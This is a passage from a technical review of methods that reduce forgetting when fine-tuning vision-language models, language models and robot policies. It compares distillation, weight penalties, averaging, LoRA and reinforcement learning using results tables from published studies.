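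Such a penalty is closely related to elastic weight consolidation. Let p̄ be the original model's class probabilities for an input and p the current model's. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σⱼ p̄ⱼ log(p̄ⱼ/pⱼ), which is zero when the two agree. For small weight changes, its average over a set of inputs is about

½(θ − θ0)ᵀF(θ − θ0),

where F is the full Fisher matrix for those inputs. EWC keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, so it can block harmless moves in which several weights change together. A penalty on outputs allows such moves, and nobody has to compute or store the matrix. The drawback is that the penalty covers only the inputs used to compute it, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal.

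### How ZSCL works

The best-known method of this kind for CLIP is ZSCL, which Zheng and colleagues introduced together with the MTIL benchmark. It combines distillation from the original model with two constraints on the weights. Each training step adds the following to ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Take a batch of reference images and a batch of texts. In the MTIL experiments, the images come from a random sample of 100,000 ImageNet pictures and the texts from Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned web images. The images need no labels and the texts need not describe them.
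2. Encode both batches with the current model and with a frozen copy of the original CLIP, and compute the similarity of every image with every text.
3. For each image, turn its similarities s₁, …, sₘ with the texts into probabilities pⱼ = exp sⱼ / Σₖ exp sₖ. Do the same with the original model's similarities to get p̄ⱼ, and compute the loss L_image = −Σⱼ p̄ⱼ log pⱼ.
4. For each text, compute the corresponding loss L_text over the images in the batch.

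Suppose the original model gives a picture of a lighthouse probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three captions, and the current model gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is then 0.90, compared with a minimum of 0.80 when the two agree. Its slope along each score is pⱼ − p̄ⱼ, so the next update raises the score of the first caption, lowers that of the second and leaves the third alone. (The formula printed in the paper has p and p̄ the other way round. That version would reward the model for giving the first caption a probability of 1, so it is presumably a slip.)

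The full training loss is

L_CE + λ(L_image + L_text) + μ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²,

with λ = 1. The last term penalises distance from a set of reference weights θ̄. Zheng and colleagues call it weight consolidation and cite the EWC paper, but it has no Fisher weights. With the original weights as the reference, it is simply L2-SP.

ZSCL also keeps a running average of the weights. After every 100 steps, it updates the average θ̂ with the current weights:

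θ̂ₜ = θₜ/(t + 1) + t·θ̂ₜ₋₁/(t + 1).

The averaged weights are the plain mean of all the snapshots so far, including the starting weights. If a weight moved steadily from 0 to 1 over the 1,000 steps of one task, the eleven evenly spaced snapshots would average 0.5, the same as WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. In real training, weights don't change at a steady rate, so the average also depends on the path they take. Taking snapshots after every step or every ten steps made little difference.

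### What each part contributes

Zheng and colleagues added the parts one at a time on MTIL, in order I.

| Version | Transfer | Avg. | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 |
| Distillation | 58.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| Distillation and running average | 62.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 |
| Distillation and weight penalty | 67.6 | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| All three (ZSCL) | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 |

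Distillation recovers 14.3 of the 24.8 points of zero-shot accuracy that plain fine-tuning loses, and also improves performance on the trained tasks. The weight penalty recovers another 8.7 points but lowers the Last score by 0.6. With all three parts, zero-shot accuracy is 1.3 points below the original. The version without the penalty has a slightly higher Last score but loses 7.2 points of zero-shot accuracy.

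Adding the running average to distillation alone raises Transfer by 3.3 points, but by only 0.5 once the penalty is in place. The running average and the penalty, which both constrain the weights, seem to have much the same effect, while the penalty and distillation have partly different effects.

The table has no row for the weight penalty without distillation. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists a baseline labelled ℓ₂, presumably such a penalty, which has a Transfer score of 60.6% in order II. In the same order, plain fine-tuning scores 46.6%, distillation with the running average scores 59.8%, and the complete ZSCL scores 64.2%. So a weight penalty and an output penalty may each prevent most of the loss alone, and the combination prevents more than either, but less than the two gains added together.

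The damage from training on MNIST in order I shows what the weight penalty adds. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two versions of the method for which Zheng and colleagues report stage-by-stage results. An asterisk marks a dataset the model had not yet trained on.

| Version | Aircraft | Flowers | Oxford Pets\* | Stanford Cars\* | SUN397\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
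| Distillation and running average | −18.8 | −29.8 | −32.9 | −27.3 | −12.9 |
| With the weight penalty as well | −2.4 | −4.3 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −1.4 |

The penalty prevented about nine tenths of the damage and lowered MNIST accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Nearly all of the harmful movement was therefore unnecessary for learning the digits.

Distillation may have missed this movement because general captions hardly test the differences between 196 car models. In the quadratic approximation, F is close to zero along directions that don't affect the reference images and texts, so distillation barely constrains movement along them. Suppose the new loss along one such direction is ½ · 0.01(θ − 1)². Without a weight penalty, training moves θ from 0 to 1, which lowers the loss by only 0.005. With a penalty of ½ · 0.1θ², θ stops at about 0.09, and most of that reduction is lost. The penalty is still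 worthwhile if an ability that the reference data doesn't test depends on θ.

The penalty lowers accuracy more on tasks that need large changes. Just after training on Aircraft, the model scored 55.1% on it with the penalty and 63.5% without. By the end of the sequence, the scores were 40.6% and 46.0%, compared with 62.0% for a model fine-tuned on Aircraft alone. In order II, however, the complete method and the version without the penalty had nearly the same Last score (83.4% and 83.3%).

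ZSCL also stayed more accurate than the original model over long training sequences, but its advantage shrank as the number of steps grew. After learning CIFAR-100 in 10, 20 or 50 steps, it classified 73.7%, 69.6% and 67.4% of images correctly. The original model scores about 66%, so ZSCL gained less than two points with 50 steps. Plain fine-tuning fell to 18.9% with the same number of steps.

All this takes extra computation. In a comparison by He and colleagues, each training step took 4.2 seconds with ZSCL and about 0.5 seconds with their own method, which trains only LoRA modules.

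### The choice of teacher and reference data

The original CLIP is a better teacher than the model from the previous task, which passes its drift on to the next model. Zheng and colleagues also tried two teachers whose weights were averages of the original and fine-tuned weights. One came within half a point of the original CLIP on both Transfer and Last, and the other lost 1.7 points on Last. The original CLIP was the best teacher for the Last score even though it never learned the tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its features being a good starting point for each new task, so that preserving them also helps later learning.

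The next table shows results for different reference data, with distillation as the only constraint. In the upper rows, the images vary and the texts are the names of the ImageNet classes. In the lower rows, the images come from ImageNet and the texts vary.

| Reference data | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Images from Flowers | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| Images from CIFAR-100 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
| Images from the current task | 56.7 | 80.2 |
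| Images from Conceptual Captions | 57.2 | 80.9 |
| Images from ImageNet | 56.8 | 83.0 |
| Class names of the current task | 51.8 | 82.0 |
| Class names of all earlier tasks | 54.0 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet class names | 56.8 | 83.0 |
| 1,000 strings of random words | 58.7 | 83.8 |
| 13,000 captions | 58.9 | 84.0 |

The variety of the texts affects zero-shot accuracy more than the variety of the images. Replacing the current task's class names with captions raises Transfer by 7.1 points, while the best and worst image sources differ by 2.5 points. Images from the current task do almost as well as ImageNet images on Transfer but worse on Last, probably because distillation on those images directly opposes what the model learns from them.

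The variety of the images also has some effect. Transfer was 56.8% with images from 1,000 ImageNet classes, 53.8% with ten classes, and 53.1% with one class, which is still 8.5 points better than no distillation. The number of images matters less. Transfer was 56.3% with a thousand images and 58.7% with a million, but it was a point higher with 10,000 than with 100,000, so differences of about a point may be noise.

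Random words work because CLIP's text encoder has limited sensitivity to word order. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the words of captions, CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 54.1% of images, down from 69.3%. Their method, LwF-VR, draws 100 strings of ten random vocabulary items per batch and uses them as imaginary classes that stand in for any class a user might later ask for.

Plain fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/32 on 80 kinds of everyday object lowered its zero-shot accuracy on 351 ImageNet classes from 62.6% to 44.2%. Distillation over the names of the 80 training classes kept it at 58.8%. Distillation over random strings kept it at 62.0%, but accuracy on the trained classes was 1.4 points lower than with plain fine-tuning. On MTIL, however, LwF-VR had almost the same Transfer score as LwF. Varied texts may not be enough over a long sequence of tasks if the teacher drifts from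 one task to the next.

The form of the loss matters too. Matching only each image's probabilities over the texts, or only each text's probabilities over the images, gave nearly the same Transfer score as matching both. But when Zheng and colleagues penalised the distance between old and new feature vectors instead, Transfer rose only from 44.6% to 47.6%. LDIFS also penalises feature distance, yet it works well. The difference may be because ZSCL trains both of CLIP's encoders. If the image and text vectors rotate together, every similarity stays the same, but a distance penalty still penalises the rotation. LDIFS trains only the image encoder, so any rotation of the image vectors away from the fixed text vectors harms predictions made with text prompts.

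### Penalising new features

SAE-FT, which Morelli and colleagues published in May 2026, also trains only the image encoder. The only images and texts it uses are the new task's images and class names. Its constraint comes from the sparse autoencoder they used to measure drift. This autoencoder describes each image vector with 16 active features from a dictionary of 2,048.

For each training image, the method compares the original vector r⁰ with the current vector r, and the original feature activations s⁰ with the current ones s. With Δr = r − r⁰ and Δs = s − s⁰, it adds two terms to the cross-entropy:

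λ₁‖Δr − W_dΔs‖² + λ₂ · (1/2048) Σₖ |sₖ|,

where the sum covers only features that were inactive in the original model. The matrix W_d turns activations back into an image vector, so the λ₁ term penalises any movement that the dictionary cannot describe. The λ₂ term penalises newly active features. Exactly 16 features are active at any time, so a new one can only appear by displacing an old one. The model is therefore pushed towards keeping the same features and changing their strengths.

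The original CLIP misclassified a test image of a pirate ship as a schooner. The schooner feature was strongest, followed by the pirate-ship feature. SAE-FT reversed their order without removing either, which corrected the classification.

The table gives results for ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The "L2 on features" row uses the plain penalty λ‖Δr‖², a version of LDIFS that applies only to the final image vector.

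| Method | ImageNet | Four shifted sets | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 86.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 83.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 86.5 |
| L2 on features | 82.8 | 64.5 | – |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 87.8 |

SAE-FT ended 1.1 points above the original model on the other datasets, where plain fine-tuning lost 3.6 points. Most of this gain comes from CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 71.2%, and ImageNet contains the CIFAR classes. Accuracy on Caltech101 was practically unchanged. All four datasets show common objects, so the results are little evidence of how SAE-FT would perform on car models or satellite images.

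The dictionary adds almost nothing to accuracy here. SAE-FT beats the plain feature penalty by 0.1 points on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are marginal and say the main benefit is being able to see which features changed.

The dictionary may help more when the original model is weak. On iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the original CLIP has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 11.0 on images from unfamiliar cameras. Unconstrained fine-tuning raised this to 35.6. The plain feature penalty slightly hindered learning, reaching 34.7, while SAE-FT reached 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6 over three runs). But the two penalties gave identical scores on a satellite dataset that was also hard for the original model.

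### Fine-tuning with the pre-training loss

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Finetune like you pretrain* (FLYP) that fine-tuning should use the loss CLIP was trained with. FLYP trains both encoders to match images with class prompts, which changes the training loss without adding a constraint.

When a batch contains many images of one class, the contrastive loss pushes each image away from the other images' captions, including correct ones. Goyal and colleagues removed these false conflicts on a medical dataset with two classes, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder also hurt accuracy, as did training both encoders with cross-entropy. Using one prompt template instead of 80 made no difference. They conclude that the benefit comes from matching the pre-training procedure exactly, but do not explain why this helps.

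The table gives their results for ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. For the last two columns, they averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, using the α that gave the highest accuracy on held-out ImageNet images.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | ImageNet, averaged | Shifted sets, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
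| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 82.2 | 58.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

FLYP scored 5.4 points higher than plain fine-tuning under distribution shift and was the most accurate method on ImageNet. Averaging added a further three points to FLYP but only one to L2-SP, which again suggests that two constraints on the weights largely overlap.

The ranking of FLYP and L2-SP reverses on other tasks. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, FLYP lowered linear-probe accuracy on five unrelated datasets as much as plain fine-tuning did, and nearly three times as much as L2-SP did.

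In their runs with ViT-B/32, where FLYP had the largest average loss, the losses depended strongly on the task. After training on Stanford Cars, FLYP lost nothing on average, while plain fine-tuning lost 1.6 points. After training on traffic signs, FLYP lost 8.5 points and plain fine-tuning lost 5.9.

FLYP's loss has no term that involves the original model, which makes these results less surprising. The loss has the same form as in pre-training, but it now compares images with a short list of class prompts instead of 32,768 varied captions. With so few distinct captions, part of the loss may do harm. For each prompt, this part compares all the images in the batch, and among images of the same class it is lowest when they all match the prompt equally well. This discourages the encoder from distinguishing a typical forest from a less typical one, a detail that other tasks might need.

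Adding a constraint on outputs to FLYP appears to repair much of the damage. CaRot adds distillation from a moving average of the model's own weights, and StarFT adds distillation from the original CLIP on specially written prompts. For the four other datasets, Morelli and colleagues list average accuracies of 85.0% for FLYP, 86.5% for CaRot and 87.3% for StarFT, compared with 86.7% for the original model. Under distribution shift, the averages are 60.6% for FLYP, 63.7% for CaRot and 64.4% for StarFT. On iWildCam, however, CaRot's F1 score on unfamiliar cameras was 29.2, much lower than FLYP's 36.6.

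### Preserving semantic geometry without outside data

Zheng and colleagues name ZSCL's need for a reference collection of images as its main limitation, and suggest generating the images instead. GIFT, a later method that relies on synthetic data, has a reported Transfer score of 65.9% and a Last score of 85.3% in order II of MTIL, both higher than ZSCL's. The Transfer score is half a point above the original model's.

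He and colleagues' method, SeGP-CL (2026), manages without outside or generated images. It starts from their finding that class probabilities change most for images near the boundary between old and new classes. This also happened with ZSCL, so they concentrate the distillation there. For each new task, the method works as follows:

1. For every class from earlier tasks, find the five new training images most similar to that class's text vector.
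2. Alter the pixels of these images slightly, by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, in ten small steps. Each step moves the image's features closer to the old class's text vector and to a stored average of its image features. The results, called anchors, look unchanged to a person but resemble the old class to the model.
3. While training on the new task, penalise the KL divergence between the previous model's probabilities for the old classes on these anchors and the current model's.
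4. For each new class, find the ten seen classes whose names are closest to it in the original text encoder. Penalise changes in the relative similarities between the new class and these neighbours.

The last step is needed because the method trains LoRA modules in both encoders, so the text vectors can drift too. For instance, this step keeps "wolf" about as close to "husky", relative to its other neighbours, as it was in the original CLIP.

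He and colleagues compared several sources of images for distillation while training ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. The changes are in percentage points, relative to LoRA without distillation.

| Images used for distillation | Accuracy on each task when new | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images of the new task | −2.8 | +1.5 |
| 28,000 captioned images, as in ZSCL | −2.3 | +1.9 |
| Similar new images, unaltered | −1.4 | +3.1 |
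| Anchors | −0.5 | +5.8 |
| Real images of old classes | −0.8 | +7.0 |
| Synthetic images of old classes | −3.8 | −3.5 |

A set of at most 450 anchors did better than 28,000 reference images, and nearly as well as real stored examples. Synthetic images made from class names did badly, in contrast to GIFT's results. He et al. suspect that the generated images look too different from the original data, which seems likely for CIFAR-100's tiny images. But the final accuracy covers only classes that the model trained on, whereas ZSCL's reference data are also meant to protect everything else.

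They also tested zero-shot accuracy on three other datasets after the ten stages. The closest competitor is the method of Huang and colleagues, which limits training when the gap between images and class names has changed too much.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.7 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
| RAPF | 79.0 | 15.2 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | 80.6 | 67.3 | 85.7 | 88.2 |
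| SeGP-CL | 84.6 | 67.6 | 84.5 | 87.7 |
| SeGP-CL without the text constraint | 84.2 | 62.4 | 82.1 | 85.2 |

RAPF, an earlier method with task-specific parts, learned CIFAR-100 reasonably well but lost most of its ability on everything else. SeGP-CL stayed within a point of the original model on Food-101 and Pets. It gained 3.2 points on ImageNet, as one might expect after training on classes that ImageNet contains.

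Without the text constraint, accuracy was between 2.4 and 5.2 points lower on these datasets but only 0.4 points lower on CIFAR-100. The anchors cover only classes from earlier tasks and use the previous model as their teacher. The text constraint is the only part that uses the original CLIP as a reference, and it seems to provide much of the protection for classes outside the sequence.

Huang and colleagues' method, which uses no distillation, did slightly better on Food-101 and Pets but learned CIFAR-100 less well. Neither result shows how the methods would perform on MTIL, where the tasks differ far more and the largest losses were on car models, aircraft and flowers.

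## Evidence from language models and robot policies

Fine-tuning a language model only on mathematics problems may make it worse at answering everyday questions, and fine-tuning a robot policy to pick up a can may make it worse at opening drawers. Researchers have tried many of the same constraints on these models as on CLIP, and some of the results differ. A language model has no separate text encoder for image vectors to drift away from, so one of the main reasons CLIP loses zero-shot ability does not apply to it.

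### How researchers measure the original ability

To measure forgetting, researchers usually test language models on general benchmarks before and after narrow training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) averages scores from three multiple-choice tests, which ask the model to choose the most likely continuation of an event, work out what a pronoun refers to, and answer school science questions. Guessing would score about 33% on average, much higher than it would on CIFAR-100, where CLIP's accuracy was measured.

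Other studies measure the loss on pre-training text, which is the loss that the quadratic model approximates. Measuring CLIP's pre-training loss would require its private training data.

A robot policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its zero-shot score is the percentage of attempts that succeed on tasks it has not trained on.

### LoRA on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on either code or mathematics. In some runs they used up to 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw text, and in others they used smaller sets of questions and answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table shows the best score on the new skill and the general score late in training, both in percent.

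| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | General, full | General, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The LoRA results here use rank 256, except for the general score of 50.9, which uses rank 64. With the code questions, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. With raw mathematical text, it scored nine points lower on the new skill and retained almost no more of its earlier ability than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics. The mathematical text consists largely of ordinary English sentences, which may be why it caused so little forgetting with either method.

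*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA also forgets less when both methods fit the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain its advantage. But LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. Xia's comparisons on CLIP used learning rates no higher than 10⁻⁴, so their results may not hold at higher rates.

### Penalties and averaging in language models

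Some of the most direct recent evidence on weight constraints comes from the language experiments in *DRIVE*, where Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on mathematics questions. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of common sense, knowledge and programming. Each cell gives general ability first, then accuracy on school mathematics.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
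|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.3 / 23.7 | 49.9 / 27.8 | 58.1 / 51.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.5 / 63.8 | 46.0 / 65.8 | 49.5 / 76.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 44.2 / 54.0 | 46.8 / 56.0 | 53.5 / 72.9 |
| Penalty on weight drift | 47.8 / 58.5 | 49.5 / 60.0 | 55.6 / 73.2 |
| LoRA | 44.4 / 61.5 | 47.8 / 63.5 | 56.9 / 74.5 |
| DRIVE | 47.6 / 63.5 | 50.9 / 64.5 | 57.5 / 77.0 |

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovered less than half of the lost general ability in all three models and lowered accuracy on the new task by 4 to 10 points. In CLIP, averaging often raised accuracy on the new task. One likely reason is that CLIP already classified ImageNet well before fine-tuning, so both sets of weights were good at the task, while the two smaller language models started with less than half of their final accuracy in mathematics. In all three models, the penalty preserved more general ability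 than averaging and gave higher accuracy on the new task, although a different mixing coefficient might have changed the ranking.

DRIVE changes how much each training example counts. Early in training it favours examples that the original model handles well, and later those that the current model still handles poorly. Adding it to the penalty on Llama-3.1-8B raised general ability by 1.3 points and mathematics by 3.0, so the choice of examples to emphasise still matters when the model's weights are constrained.

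Penalising changes to weights according to their estimated importance can also help. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) does this for LoRA's weights, measuring importance by the curvature of the original training loss, which it estimates from substitute data. With a diagonal approximation of the curvature, the model lost about four percentage points less general ability than with plain LoRA. Broader substitute data preserved more of that ability, much as varied captions did in ZSCL.

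Watts and colleagues found that elastic weight consolidation gave a better trade-off on models pre-trained with sharpness-aware minimisation than on conventionally trained ones.

### Reinforcement learning and divergence in outputs

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*, training Qwen 2.5 3B separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot policy with seven billion weights to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

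One study trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning a new skill and keeping earlier abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier abilities hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill but lost much more, most clearly in mathematics.

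Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues then tested, the best predictor of the loss under both methods was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL divergence between the original model's outputs π₀ and the fine-tuned model's outputs π, averaged over inputs from the new task. They tested it most thoroughly on a small network trained to identify whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of outputs were equally accurate. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned before. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for changes in the weights, depending on the measure, and 52% to 55% for changes in the internal features.

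In Xia's CLIP experiments, feature similarity and weight change both correlated closely with retention. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, because Xia used the same kind of loss in every run, while they compared different kinds. The same amount of feature change may do more harm under one loss than another.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and wrong answers with a total probability of 0.4. If we keep only the correct answers and rescale, their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. The new distribution's divergence from the original is log(1/0.6) = 0.51, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead learns to match a supervised dataset that always gives the second answer, the divergence is log(1/0.1)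 = 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for success-or-failure rewards, under the idealised assumption that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Their proof concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), while their best predictor of forgetting was the reverse, KL(π₀ ‖ π). In the digit experiment, however, KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well (93%).

Two further experiments suggest that the answers a model is trained on matter more than the training algorithm. In the first, a model given supervised training on the labels closest to the original model's outputs forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher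 has learned the new task while staying close to the original model.

The divergence predicts forgetting less well in language models. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

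Much of this advantage would disappear for a CLIP classifier, because each image usually has one correct class. If the model gives that class probability p, its expected reward is p, and the gradient of p is

∇p = p∇log p.

If a classifier were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, its expected update would be the cross-entropy update multiplied by p, the model's probability for the correct class. Reinforcement learning would therefore give more weight to images that the model already classifies well, but it could not choose among correct answers, because each image has only one. *Upweighting Easy Samples* applies nearly the same weighting to supervised training. Its factor is exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the original model's loss on the image. When τ = 1, this factor equals the original model's probability for the correct class.

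### Longer pre-training and fragility

A better original model does not always give a better fine-tuned one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each on conversations with an assistant. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more data, but after fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on general benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. It also followed instructions less well, so it had not simply lost general ability in exchange for following instructions better.

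To find out why, Springer and colleagues pre-trained much smaller models and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pre-trained for longer. In the quadratic model, this corresponds to higher average curvature around θ0.

The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, while the effect began in OLMo-1B at around 2,500, so the larger model may not have been trained long enough to show it.

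The learning rate may matter more than the amount of data. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* examines SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate was held constant for most of pre-training. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This evidence is correlational, as the paper notes. The final rate also cannot explain the differences between the small models of Springer and colleagues, because all of them ended at zero, though the longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

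Watts and colleagues varied the length of this final decay in a model with 60 million weights. Spreading it over 20% of pre-training gave the best model before fine-tuning, but 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning on code. None of these experiments used CLIP, so they don't show whether its developers could have made it less fragile in this way.

### MAPS

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that start from a model already trained on images and text. Many combine two image encoders: DINOv2, which captures shape and depth, and SigLIP, which learned from captioned images as CLIP did. Language layers then turn the encoders' features and the instruction into actions. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these parts should stay close to their original weights.

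The first experiment froze different parts of MiniVLA-OFT, a small vision-language-action model, during training on four simulated tasks. The fully fine-tuned model succeeded in 8.9% of attempts in changed scenes or with new objects. Freezing only the DINOv2 vision encoder raised this to 33.6%, and freezing only the SigLIP vision encoder raised it to 29.7%. Freezing both gave 15.0%, and freezing the language layers left the robot almost unable to act.

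MAPS replaces freezing with selective projection decay, but varies its strength through the model. For layer k of K, the strength is

λₖ = λ_max(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)).

With five layers and λ_max = 0.5, the constraint strengths are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The constraint weakens from DINOv2 through SigLIP to the last language layers, so the vision layers change least and the layers nearest the actions change freely. New parts have no original weights, so they train without a constraint.

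| Model | Trained tasks, plain | Trained tasks, MAPS | Changed tasks, plain | Changed tasks, MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA-VQ | 44.0 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 34.4 |
| MiniVLA-OFT | 13.5 | 30.0 | 8.9 | 35.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0 | 23.0 | 8.7 | 17.1 |

The gain varies widely between models. For MiniVLA-OFT, uniform selective projection decay reached only 13.6% on the changed tasks, which supports treating the parts of the model differently. But freezing DINOv2 alone came within about two points of MAPS, so most of the benefit may come from protecting that encoder.

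On a real robot arm, MAPS raised the number of successes on changed tasks from 9 to 21 out of 40 attempts. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, it also improved the average on unfamiliar tasks for all four models tested, but the best average was only 7.0%.

These results measure how well a new skill generalises. The original vision-language models could not control a robot, so they had no earlier success rate to retain. Huang and colleagues infer from the robots' performance and the smaller weight changes that MAPS preserves visual knowledge. This is less direct than retesting CLIP on its old tasks.

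### Sequential reinforcement learning of robot policies

*Simple Recipe Works*, from March 2026, starts with policies that can already control a robot. The main experiments used LoRA and reinforcement learning to train OpenVLA-OFT, which has seven billion weights, on one LIBERO task after another. The policy received a reward only for completing the task. For each of three groups of tasks, the table gives success rates on the trained tasks and on held-out tasks.

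| Method | Spatial, trained | Spatial, held out | Object, trained | Object, held out | Long, trained | Long, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 56.9 | 51.5 | 55.6 | 19.6 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| Plain sequential training | 81.2 | 57.1 | 93.2 | 25.4 | 89.8 | 86.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.1 | 52.6 | 82.6 | 25.3 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 | 49.2 | 88.8 | 26.7 | 88.8 | 83.2 |
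| Weight merging | 66.0 | 53.7 | 76.6 | 22.5 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| All tasks together | 85.8 | 51.2 | 95.7 | 27.6 | 90.5 | 85.2 |

Plain sequential training raised zero-shot success in all three groups and caused almost no forgetting of earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation and weight merging mainly slowed learning, because there was little damage to prevent. The result also held in three other task orders and with two other policies. When the camera position changed between tasks, held-out success fell by only 0.6 points. In a sequence of 30 tasks, the policy retained most of what it had learned.

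Changing any one of three conditions removed the protection. These figures are for the Spatial tasks, and forgetting is in percentage points.

| Version | Trained tasks | Forgetting | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Policy with 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

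The first change fits the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already takes, while demonstrations can push it towards actions it would almost never take. A success-or-failure reward also carries at most one bit of information per attempt, far less than a full demonstration, so it may require less change to the model. A policy that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, but these policies already succeeded in more than half of their attempts on the training tasks.

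Model size is harder to isolate, since the small policy also had a different design and pre-training. *Simple Recipe Works* proposes that a large model has more directions in which it can change without affecting old abilities. To test this, it computes

Σᵢ fᵢgᵢ² / Σᵢ gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the new task's gradient for weight i and fᵢ is that weight's estimated importance to the pre-training tasks. The average was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, which agrees with the proposal. But the calculation divides every importance by the largest one in the same model, so a single extreme weight in the large model could also produce the lower value.

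The benefit of LoRA does not seem to come from its low rank. Raising the rank from 32 to 512 gave the weight changes an average effective rank of 303, close to the 325 of full fine-tuning, but forgetting was still only 0.6 points. Full fine-tuning changed the weights about ten times as much, measured by the sum of the singular values, and spread the changes much less evenly across the layers. The paper emphasises the unevenness, but the size of the changes could explain the damage just as well. Testing full fine-tuning at several lower learning rates would help to separate the two explanations.

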